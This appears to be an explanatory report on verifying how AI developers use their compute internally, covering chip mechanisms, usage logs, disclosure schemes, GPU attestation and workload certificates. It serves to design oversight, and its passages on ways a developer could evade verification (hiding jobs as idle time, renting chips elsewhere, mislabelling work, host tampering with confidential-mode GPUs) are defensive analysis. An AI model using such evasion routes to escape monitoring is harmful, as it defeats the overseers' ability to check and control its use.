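# Verifying internal AI use with hardware-enabled mechanisms

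## Internal AI use and the hardware proposals that might reach it

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are security or reporting functions, built into AI chips or attached to them in the data centre, that support rules on how the chips may be used. Researchers and policy analysts first proposed them to keep exported chips away from forbidden buyers and to enforce limits on very large training runs. Attention has since turned to what AI developers do with their own chips out of public view: the models they train, the experiments they run and the research they delegate to AI agents. Whether the same mechanisms could let an outsider check that work is a harder question than whether they could serve their original purposes.

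### Chips, clusters and the jobs they run

A data-centre AI chip, such as NVIDIA's H100 or a Google TPU, is a processor designed to multiply large grids of numbers very fast. Each chip has its own fast memory, which holds a model's weights, or some of them if the model is large. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Large models need many chips at once, so developers join the chips with very fast links. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses the speed of those links to distinguish such chips from the graphics cards in gaming computers. The linked equipment forms a cluster, and the data centre is the building that houses and powers it.

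A workload is one job run on the chips. In training, the chips repeatedly pass data through the model, measure its error, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. The largest training runs last weeks or months. In inference, the weights stay fixed, and the model answers a request one word or part of a word at a time.

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. The developer sets the model a task, such as a programming problem with automatic tests, and has it make many attempts, known as rollouts. A grader scores them, and a training step then shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Producing the attempts is ordinary inference, and when each attempt is long it can take up most of the chip time. A cluster running reinforcement learning therefore spends many of its hours on the same kind of work as a cluster serving customers.

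Internal use means everything a developer does with its chips except serving outside customers: training, experiments, evaluations and the work of its own AI agents. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, divides a developer's compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) among customers, capability research and safety research, and notes that all three draw on the same chips, so giving more to one leaves less for the others. Economists in this debate tend to call the customers' share "inference", which is convenient but slightly misleading because a developer's own agents also run by inference. An agent that writes training code overnight counts as internal use, even though it may be the same model that answers customers on neighbouring chips.

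### Why outsiders want to check

Companies' internal use of AI became a public concern because AI models can do AI research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which better models speed up the research that produces the next model. This happens inside the company, and the public sees only the models the company chooses to release.

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatories on July 28, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter. The signatories wanted the option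 to slow down, not an immediate slowdown, because competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They did not name any specific "technical and governance tools".

A week later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals. One would require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research with published results, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Another would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Both would restrict research but not service to outside customers. In August, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, similarly recommended that once some kind of automated research crosses a risk threshold, companies be encouraged to move chips and talent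 from it to deployment, new applications or safety. It also recommended that government and industry prototype verification technology together, up to and including a fully verifiable data centre.

Rules like these depend on figures that only the company has and may have reason to distort. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) infers, partly from Anthropic's statements about delaying and limiting releases, that Anthropic keeps compute for research when it could sell that compute to customers. The inference rests on the company's conduct rather than on measurements of its clusters. If it is right, a cap on research takes away compute that the company values more than the revenue from selling it.

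### One developer, two promises

Suppose a developer with 10,000 AI chips promises to declare every training run and to use at most 20% of its compute for capabilities research, which means work meant to make AI systems more capable. Safety research, product work and serving customers don't count toward the 20%.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for counting compute, intended for cloud providers that report on their customers:

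Compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. An H100 has a peak of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 such chips perform about 10²⁵ operations in a 30-day month (about 2.6 million seconds). The developer may use about 2 × 10²⁴ of these operations for capabilities research, which is as many as 2,000 of the chips perform in the month.

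Gan's scenario assumes that a developer at full speed puts half of its compute into capability research and 5% into safety. Nobody outside the companies can say how close these figures are to actual practice. In the same model, the pace of progress varies with the square root of research compute, so a cap that cut capability research from 50% to 20% of compute would slow progress to about 63% of its former pace (the square root of 0.4). But Gan also assumes that total compute doubles every six months, so 20% of the larger stock would equal the old 50% after about eight months. To judge how much the cap limits research, a verifier would therefore need to know the developer's total compute each month as well as the promised percentage.

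The example is small by industry standards. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes frontier developers as using, for instance, more than 100,000 H100s to train a system.

In computer science terms, the developer making such claims is the prover, and the party checking them is the verifier. The verifier might be a regulator, a foreign government or an independent body, and it does not take the prover's word for anything that matters. Shavit models the prover as a "covert adversary", a party that may gain by breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still look compliant. That seems about right for a company that has made a public promise. It has a reputation to protect, so a decent chance of exposure may be enough to deter it.

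### Hashes and signatures

Two tools from cryptography recur in nearly all the hardware proposals.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file or find a second file that matches it. So the developer can hash a month's training log, hand over only the hash, and keep the log secret. If the verifier asks for the log a year later, it hashes what it receives and compares the two hashes. A match shows that the developer has not altered the log since handing over the hash. Cryptographers call this a commitment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to all the data entering or leaving a data centre. The verifier collects hashes as the traffic passes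 and can later demand the data behind any of them.

A digital signature shows where a message came from. The signer keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. If the manufacturer seals a private key inside a chip, the chip can sign statements about itself, such as which software it loaded at start-up. The chip's owner cannot forge these statements without extracting the key.

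Hashes and signatures fix who stated what and when, so a developer who lies has to do so early, and the lie has to hold up in every later check against other evidence. They don't make a record true, because a developer can commit to a false log and a chip can sign whatever its software sends it.

### What the first proposals were for

Shavit's 2023 scheme was an early full design for verifying large training runs. Firmware (low-level software built into a device) makes each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights, and must show that retraining from the transcript would have led to the weights in the snapshot. Governments track chips through the supply chain so that nobody can build up a secret stock, and inspectors examine a random sample of chips. A verifier could then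 learn how much compute a run used, what kind of data went in, or how much of the training was reinforcement learning. Shavit excluded small training runs and the use of finished models. He also pointed out that training a beneficial model and training a criminal one take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data, so they look alike from outside.

Export controls created the more immediate demand. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. When it tightened the rules a year later, the Commerce Department asked for hardware that could limit the training of large, potentially dangerous models, and raised the prospect of exempting chips that had it. *Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, took up the idea. It treats export enforcement as a promising near-term use and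 international agreements on large-scale training and deployment as a later one. In a working paper the same year, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, examined which mechanisms might qualify a chip for such an exemption.

The set of proposed mechanisms had settled by December 2024. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) gives three examples. A location check times a chip's replies to servers at known places, which puts an upper limit on its distance from them. A bandwidth limit restricts how many chips can exchange data at high speed, and so how large a model they can train together. An offline licence permits a fixed amount of work, after which the chip slows down or stops until its owner obtains a new one.

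Hardware proposals became more ambitious in 2025. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discussed a dedicated on-device processor that would produce verifiable claims about an AI chip's past and future behaviour, and thought its most distinctive use would be in international agreements. O'Gara and colleagues listed verifiable training and inference first among their mechanisms, and counted network cards and switches as relevant hardware alongside the chips.

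### Where those designs fall short

If the older designs were applied to the developer with 10,000 chips, a location check would confirm that the chips are in the right building, which is not in doubt. An offline licence would help to establish the total amount of work the chips do, but it meters a customer's question and a research experiment in the same way. A bandwidth limit would stop the developer from training one giant model on all 10,000 chips, but not from running hundreds of small experiments on a handful of chips each, or large numbers of research agents.

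Reporting thresholds also miss the same work. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Even if the developer put its whole compute allowance for capabilities research into a single training run, it would need about four years to reach that threshold.

Shavit's snapshots reveal more, because they tie a chip to a particular model. But they record the model's weights, which inference doesn't change. If 1,000 chips serve a model to customers and another 1,000 run the same model as research agents, the two groups' snapshots will match.

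Much of this gap is deliberate. Shavit wanted a system that could not police small-scale computing, as a safeguard against authoritarian governments, and O'Gara and colleagues valued limits on cluster size partly because they would not affect smaller training jobs or inference. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, likewise consider only "large-scale" use, which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. They warn that verification based on sampling and estimates may not be able to tell small violations from statistical noise. In the example, a developer that spends 25% on capabilities research instead of 20% has diverted the output of 500 chips. That breaks the promise but falls below the scale for which Baker and colleagues designed their methods.

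Chips are easier to locate when the target is a well-known developer with declared data centres rather than a smuggler who hides them. The verifier knows where to find at least the chips it has been told about, but still has to find out what is happening inside the data centres.

### Accuracy, compliance and completeness

Verification starts from a declaration, the prover's confidential statement of what chips it has and what it did with them. A verifier must check three things: that the chips did what the prover claims (accuracy), that the rule allows the declared work (compliance), and that the declaration leaves nothing out (completeness). Baker and colleagues divide the problem in nearly the same way, but they split completeness into two checks, one for hidden work on known chips and one for hidden chips.

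| Test | Subgoal in Baker and colleagues | A breach by the developer with 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.A: declared uses took place as declared | It reports a reinforcement learning run as customer service |
| Compliance | 1.B: declared uses have the required properties | It truthfully reports 30% of its compute as capabilities research |
| Completeness | 2.A: no large undeclared uses of declared clusters | It trains a model on its own chips and reports nothing |
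| Completeness | 2.B: no large undeclared clusters | It rents 2,000 more chips under another company's name |

A regime is only about as strong as its weakest subgoal, because a prover who wants to cheat will pick the route least likely to be caught. If the verifier would detect a false declaration nine times in ten but an undeclared job only once in ten, a cheating prover will leave the job undeclared, and the verifier's ability to detect false declarations won't help. Baker and colleagues add that this rule of thumb ignores a prover who spreads small violations over several subgoals.

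The developer's first promise, that it has declared every training run, is most vulnerable on completeness, because no number of accurate declarations can establish that there are no other runs. The 20% cap also depends on completeness. If the developer uses its full allowance on its own chips, equal to 2,000 chips, and runs only capabilities research on the 2,000 rented ones, the true share is 4,000 chips out of 12,000, or 33%.

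Compliance raises a different difficulty. The methods of Baker and colleagues apply to rules that people can state as measurable properties of models, data and code, such as a test score or the presence of forbidden data. The phrase "meant to make AI systems more capable" instead describes a purpose, and two jobs with different purposes may run nearly identical code.

Baker and colleagues observe that a narrower claim, such as a positive one about how a developer used its compute, may let the verifier skip or simplify some subgoals. The developer could try to prove that it kept to its cap by showing that at least 80% of its compute went to customers and other permitted work. The verifier would then not need to examine the remaining 20% to enforce the cap, but it would still have to rule out hidden chips and separately check the promise to declare every training run. However, serving customers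 can itself contribute to research. The AI Futures Project points out that a developer could have an outside company, as a customer, produce reinforcement learning rollouts and send back the graded results. It suggests that developers also promise not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on data from customers, and a verifier would have to check those promises too.

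## Logging compute and disclosing how it is divided

A developer that promises to use at most 20% of its compute for capabilities research needs a way to calculate that percentage. The obvious basis is a usage log that records every workload, which chips it ran on and for how long. Signed reports from chips and re-runs of past work are ways to check this log, so they are of little use until someone decides what it should record.

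In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out a detailed plan in which AI companies would log all their compute, publish how they had divided it about every two weeks, and have an outside auditor verify the figures. The companies would then move compute away from capabilities research. In a post of the same title on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimated that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway period of AI-driven AI research, by a year. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and weren't very confident in any given detail.

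### What each entry holds

The log counts GPU-hours, meaning one AI chip for one hour. Every entry gives the type of chip, the time window and the GPU-hours. The other details depend on which of four types the workload belongs to:

| Workload type | Who ran it | Model | Data | Transcript | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | Owner | Not listed | Code and datasets | Not listed | Jobs and agents it started; the agent that started it |
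| External inference (serving customers) | Customer's access key or login | Yes | Tokens | Yes, except under zero data retention | Whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal inference | Access key | Yes | Tokens | Yes, except under zero data retention | Whether the output feeds into training; research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner | Yes | Tokens | Yes, unless the input is under zero data retention | The workloads it monitors |

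Under zero data retention, the company doesn't store the text of a customer's requests. For those requests, the log would record the access key, the model used and the number of tokens (the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes). An auditor could therefore confirm how much work the model did for that customer, but not what the work was about.

In one invented entry, a researcher called mchen uses 96,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA's GB200 chips to run a training script on a dataset named web-mix-v9. That is equivalent to about 286 chips running continuously for two weeks.

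The links matter because agents now start much of the work. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to improve a training method, and the agent launches 40 small experiments overnight. The log lists the agent's own compute under internal inference and the experiments under R&D. The links let an auditor trace any experiment back to the agent and count all of this compute as capabilities research. The column on training addresses the concern that a developer could have customers produce its training data. If the developer trains on a customer's conversation, the compute that produced the conversation also counts towards capabilities.

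### Which chips count, and for how much

Dean and Larsen want the log to cover all the compute a company uses. This is better than covering only the compute it owns, because some of the largest developers own few of the chips they use. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent from cloud companies, and Anthropic has also agreed to rent an entire data centre from its competitor xAI.

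It can also be unclear which chips count as used by a developer. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on chips that Microsoft runs. OpenAI takes a share of the revenue but has no operational control over the chips, and Epoch AI calls it debatable whether they belong in OpenAI's total. Counting them might increase that total by around 25%. For the developer with 10,000 chips, that would mean another 2,500 in a partner's data centre, all serving customers. If the partner's chips count, the 2,000 chips used for capabilities research make up 16% of the total instead of 20%, and the developer can move another 500 chips to research without breaking its promise.

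The problem is larger at Google. Epoch AI estimates that Google was operating the equivalent of about 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, and guesses that slightly under half served Google DeepMind, its frontier AI laboratory, and DeepMind's models. The rest went to cloud customers and to systems such as recommendation engines. Capping capabilities research at 20% of the whole company's compute would allow more than twice as much of it as capping it at 20% of DeepMind's share.

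The log must also add up chips of very different strength. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's version is based on peak operations per second, so a chip with twice the peak speed of an H100 counts as two. Peak speed is easy to look up, but it is only one measure of what a chip can do. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6×, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6×. Newer chips have evidently improved much more at running agents than their peak speeds suggest.

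Whether a developer has kept its promise can depend on how the chips are weighted. Suppose half of the 10,000 chips are a newer model that has 2.5 times the peak speed of the older one but runs agents five times as fast. Weighted by peak speed, the total is 17,500 units. If 1,400 of the newer chips are used for capabilities research, they account for 3,500 units, or exactly 20%. Weighted by agent speed, the same chips account for 7,000 of 30,000 units, or 23%. If the research uses 3,500 of the older chips instead, its share is still 20% by peak speed but only 12% by agent speed. Dean and Larsen would make companies publish their conversion ratios. Readers could then spot an odd choice of weights, but to recalculate the share they would also need the hours for each type of chip.

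GPU-hours also leave out utilisation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% for ordinary training and less for reinforcement learning. If research takes 20% of the chip-hours at 30% utilisation while everything else runs at 15%, research performs a third of all the operations. If the two rates are swapped, it performs 11%. The second case is plausible because experiments lose time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. A promise of "20% of compute" should therefore specify chip-hours or operations, and a log in GPU-hours can directly verify only a promise about chip-hours.

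### From entries to a public disclosure

Once the company has converted its hours into a common unit, it uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the workloads into capabilities and non-capabilities. Dean and Larsen count anything with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. They admit they can't draw this line precisely. The company then estimates its idle compute from spare chips, downtime, and new racks not yet in service.

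Their two example disclosures show the same company with and without pacing:

| Share of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers (monitors that check for misuse) | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
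| **Total counted as capabilities** | **66%** | **20%** |

The 1% in the second column is the 20% total minus the 19% for R&D. Internal inference has no separate row because the company divides it between capabilities and safety work, so a reader of the disclosure could not tell how much of the 64% went to training and experiments and how much to the company's own agents.

Idle compute can make minimum shares impossible to meet. The AI Futures Project's August minimums for customers and safety research add up to 95%, so a company with 7% of its compute idle could not meet them even if it did no capabilities research, unless the rule excluded idle chips from the total. A cap on capabilities research doesn't have this problem, but it gives the company a reason to report a large total that includes idle chips.

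Besides the percentages, each disclosure would explain the method, list discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and estimate the error. It would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. A project that used 10% of the non-capabilities compute would have a 96% chance of appearing among 30 independent draws (1 − 0.9³⁰), and one that used 1% would have a 26% chance. If the smaller project ran for a year, with a new sample every two weeks, it would almost certainly be drawn. Because the company writes the descriptions, sampling works best against projects that are hard to describe as harmless.

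Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel with penalties for false statements. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of frontier developers, and moving to financial filings or dedicated regulation as soon as possible. They think this would make chief executives and boards check their own numbers much more carefully before signing, but it would not rule out executives lying or staff conspiring without the leadership's knowledge.

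### How developers divide their compute today

A few real figures exist, mostly for spending. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, gives a rough version of such a disclosure. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion. Most of it went to R&D, and by estimate less than a third went to serving customers. The unpaced example is roughly consistent with these figures, although the filing's "R&D" may not mean the same as "capabilities R&D".

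However, half-yearly figures quickly become outdated. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than in the previous two quarters combined.

R&D in turn consists mostly of work that never produces a released model. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on R&D compute with the cost of their final training runs, the ones that produce the models the public sees:

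| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. A rule that covered only the training of released models would therefore miss roughly 77–90% of these companies' spending on R&D compute.

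For the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu took total R&D spending from stock-market filings and estimated the cost of each training run with a formula:

Cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The first part divides the number of operations by the number one chip performs in an hour, which gives the GPU-hours. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10²⁴ operations on chips with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second needs about 1.1 million GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, it costs $2.2 million. But Denain and Wu had to allow for utilisation from 15% to 35% and prices from $1.50 to $3, which puts the cost of the same run anywhere from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. Their result for MiniMax also depends heavily on one video model whose training compute they could only guess. Without that model, the company's share falls to about 12%.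 A log would remove most of this guesswork by recording the GPU-hours directly.

Public evidence is thinnest on internal inference, which appears to be growing fastest. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measures that use at the prices OpenAI charges customers, so the trend doesn't directly show what share of OpenAI's chips the agents use. If use kept doubling every month, it would grow 64-fold in six months, and an annual disclosure would be out of date almost as soon as it appeared.

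Researchers also want this data to measure how far AI has automated AI research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics of the extent and effects of this automation. Metric 12 is compute distribution, or how a company's compute use divides among activities. They group it with headcount and capital's share of research spending as an organisational indicator of automation, and consider it relatively easy for companies to track. They think no single metric is reliable, so they would read it alongside the others.

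Chan and colleagues are more cautious than Dean and Larsen about publication. They recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public, while independent researchers estimate the distribution from public sources. People could tell from an industry total that research agents were taking up more and more compute, but not whether a particular developer had kept to 20%.

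### How wrong a disclosure could be

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic scheme could verify a slowdown. Under a binding cap, a company that reports honestly has to give up research it badly wants to do, and they argue that the baseline log could not withstand the resulting pressure to cheat. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, has the auditor check the claimed division for accuracy and completeness. He argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development depends on both, even one that only delays internal use of new models, because a company could always break the rule on unmonitored chips.

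Dean and Larsen worry most that capabilities work will be done on outside compute or filed under another heading. Neither requires an outright lie. If hundreds of researchers label their own projects and each gives doubtful cases the convenient label, the reported total can be far off even if nobody meant to deceive the auditor.

They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. This figure is a projection based on their reasoning about how well a strengthened audit would withstand the forms of cheating they foresee. The scheme has not been implemented, so no one has measured its error rate at a company.

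What 6% means for the developer's promise depends on whether it is a relative error or a number of percentage points:

| Meaning of "6%" | True share when the developer reports 20% | Chips over the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Relative error (6% of the reported figure) | Up to 21.2% | 120 |
| Percentage points (6% of all compute) | Up to 26% | 600 |

Percentage points are the more natural reading of the margin of error, since every line of the disclosure is a share of all compute, and so is any work that the developer hides or mislabels. They are also the safer assumption for a verifier. If the margin is in percentage points, the developer in the earlier example could use 25% of its compute for capabilities research, report 20%, and stay within the margin. To be confident that the true share was no higher than 20%, the verifier would have to insist on a reported share of no more than 14%.

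How much a six-point error matters depends on the cap. If progress varies with the square root of research compute, as Gan assumes, going from 20% to 26% speeds up progress by 14%, which a regulator might tolerate. But the August proposal would leave at most 5% for capabilities, and the same error could more than double that share.

### Software logs and hardware-sealed logs

Dean and Larsen's log is a database in the company's own software. Much of it belongs there, because only the company's systems hold the name of a job's owner, the customer's access key, or the link from an agent to the experiments it launched. Keeping the log also takes little extra work, since any large cluster already needs scheduling software to assign jobs to chips, and that software can write most of the entries. But whoever administers the database can change an entry, delete it, or arrange for a job to run without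 one. Daily hashes of the log would expose later changes, but not entries that were false when written.

Such records can be incomplete even when nobody is trying to cheat. In October 2026, METR, an independent evaluation group, reported gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents.

In a hardware-sealed log, the chip itself would record at fixed intervals how long it had been active, how many operations it had performed and which software it had loaded. It would add a hash of the previous record, so that a missing record would break the chain of hashes, and then sign the result. The verifier would collect these records and compare them with the company's database.

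Over two weeks, 10,000 chips provide 3.36 million chip-hours (10,000 × 336), and the entries in the developer's log, including idle time, must add up to that number. If the log is kept only in software, the developer can hide a job by leaving it out and reporting the hours as idle. If signed records show that the chips were busy, the developer has to assign those hours to a declared job. It can then hide work on known chips only by mislabelling it, and an auditor can question the label.

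Today's chips have some of the parts needed to log compute. NVIDIA's H100 contains a private key and can sign a report on the low-level software and settings it started with. It also measures its own power draw, temperature and activity. But those measurements pass through software on a host computer that the operator controls, and the signed report covers the chip's state rather than the work that follows. The H100 also lacks a tamper-proof running total of its work and a clock that a verifier could trust without relying on the operator. The offline licences proposed for export control would need a similar counter. The on-device processor that Aarne and Petrie discuss is one way to supply the missing parts.

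A sealed log would also have to work on chips from different manufacturers. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic rents large numbers of Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's processors. If only one of these chip types produced signed records, the developer could do its undeclared work on the other two.

Even if every chip were covered, hardware could verify only some of the fields in Dean and Larsen's table. A chip can measure its hours, and it can sign a hash of the code and weights it loaded if trusted software computes the hash. It cannot determine who requested a job or why. Even if the 3.36 million hours were beyond dispute, the 20% figure would still depend on how the developer labeled those hours.

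## Attestation: proving which software and model ran

A verifier can trust a chip's report of the code and weights it loaded only if it can also trust the software that hashed them. With attestation, the chip also signs a report on that software, so the verifier can check remotely what the machine loaded at startup.

### One attestation, step by step

NVIDIA has published little about how an H100 proves its state to a verifier, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced the procedure together in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, partly by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and the chip.

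The procedure starts in the factory, where NVIDIA burns a different secret key into fuses on each chip. Nobody can rewrite the key, and only a security processor inside the chip can read it. NVIDIA also signs a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of AI chip that NVIDIA makes).

When the chip powers on, it loads its firmware in stages. A small program in permanent memory starts first, and each stage must carry a valid signature from NVIDIA before it can run. This is secure boot. Attestation also needs a record of what the machine loaded. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes a common method, in which the hardware hashes each stage and mixes the hash into a protected register:

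New register value = hash(old register value, hash of the next stage)

Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so changing any stage, or the order in which the stages load, changes the final value. Engineers call this kind of hash a measurement. The H100 combines its secret key with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, the attestation key, which it uses to sign reports.

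The verifier sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The chip must include the nonce in its signed report, so the developer can't reuse an old report from when the chip ran different software. An H100's report has 64 entries, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the driver and firmware versions.

To check the signature, the verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate in the chain is no longer valid. It then compares the measurements with the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for those versions. Any mismatch means the chip is not in the expected state. If everything matches, the verifier knows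 that a genuine H100 loaded known firmware, provided the chip's keys and NVIDIA's keys are still secret.

### From the processor to the GPU

A report on a GPU's firmware does not identify the model or program the GPU is running. The CPU, the server's general-purpose processor, sends both to the GPU, so the verifier also needs a report from the CPU.

Modern server CPUs offer a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. Early versions, such as Intel's SGX, protected a single application and required specially written software. Newer versions, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). The hypervisor, the program that runs a server's virtual machines, can normally read their memory. With TDX or SEV-SNP, the CPU encrypts a virtual machine's memory with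 a key that the hypervisor never receives. The CPU also signs a measurement of what the virtual machine contained at launch. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine, and it can run ordinary software.

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, introduced with the H100, extends this protection to the GPU. The driver inside the confidential virtual machine and a control processor on the GPU establish a shared secret and derive from it separate keys for different kinds of traffic. Data leaves the virtual machine encrypted, passes through a buffer that the host computer can see, and is decrypted only in a protected region of the GPU's memory.

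A firewall also stops the host from reading or changing most of the GPU's settings. Gu and colleagues tested it by trying to read all 4.2 million addresses through which a host normally controls an H100. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned values, and NVIDIA has not documented what those addresses do. They also found that the host could alter some of the unencrypted information sent with commands to the GPU. An attacker might be able to use this to reorder, repeat or drop commands, so even a sound report on the software leaves some doubt about what the GPU executed.

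The CPU's and GPU's attestation reports cover different software. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that a GPU still passed attestation after they loaded a modified version of its driver. The reply explained that the GPU's report covers the firmware the GPU runs itself, while the driver runs on the CPU, so the CPU's measurement has to cover it. Intel therefore offers a combined check, in which its service verifies the CPU's report and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service.

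Cloud customers use these features to keep the owner of the machine away from their data. A verifier of internal use needs the signed measurement more than the secrecy, because the developer often controls the machine, the software and the data. The verifier still has to interpret the measurement, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* cautions that the technology "does not certify a workload by itself".

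### Models spread over many chips

The first software releases for the H100 allowed only one GPU in each confidential virtual machine, which is too little for a frontier model. NVIDIA later added a mode that protects and attests to all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. This mode leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted for speed.

The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts that traffic as well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs with and without protection on a server with eight B200s. Protection reduced throughput by about 1–3% for serving a large model with tuned software, but could reduce it by 30–40% with standard settings. Training steps took 11–13% longer, or 24% longer with less precise 8-bit numbers. The training slowdown comes entirely from encrypting the data that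 the GPUs exchange. If the developer's 2,000 research chips only did this kind of training, a 13% increase in step time would be equivalent to losing about 230 of them.

Jobs that span several servers face a bigger obstacle, because confidential mode blocks GPUs in different servers from exchanging data directly over the network, as they normally do. The data has to travel from the first GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the second GPU. The encrypted link between a CPU and a GPU carries only about 10 gigabytes a second. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect on large jobs, but a training run on all 10,000 chips would involve 1,250 such servers, and the overhead is likely to be much higher than 13%.

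NVIDIA's latest generation, Rubin, protects a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs as a single domain, and NVIDIA lists the rack as in full production. The developer's 10,000 chips would fill 139 of these racks. Many small experiments and research agents would fit inside one rack, but the largest training runs would not. The older proposals have the opposite gap.

### Certificates for individual workloads

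A verifier of internal use wants statements about jobs, for example that a model came from certain code and data, or that it produced a certain batch of outputs. Baker and colleagues call signed statements of this kind hardware-backed workload certificates and outline how a cluster could issue them. Their design depends on a form of secure boot that the developer can't secretly turn off, so that every chip always runs system software (firmware and an operating system) that the verifier accepts.

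When the developer loads a job, it must declare whether the job is training or inference and where the weights, training data and user data will be in memory. The system software then checks the declaration against the code and the movement of data. It can't assume that whatever enters the cluster is training data and whatever leaves is the trained model, because a developer could disguise a model as harmless output or generate training data inside the cluster. During training, however, the chips repeatedly combine their results to update the weights, and the weights are the main product at the end. If the developer declared a reinforcement learning run as customer service, the training steps should reveal it.

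These tests could run directly on the cluster. The verifier could also run them in a trusted execution environment, which would keep the details of the tests from the developer. Alternatively, the system software could sign a log of the job, and the verifier would test the log later on a separate cluster that both sides trust. Compliance tests, such as a safety evaluation of the certified weights, could run in any of these ways. The UK government's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

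Accurate certificates don't help if the developer can throw away the inconvenient ones. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to expose a missing certificate, which a verifier could combine:

| Method | How it would expose a missing certificate |
|---|---|
| Secure storage | The chip keeps a count of its certificates that can only go up. If the count is 500 and the verifier has 499, one is missing. |
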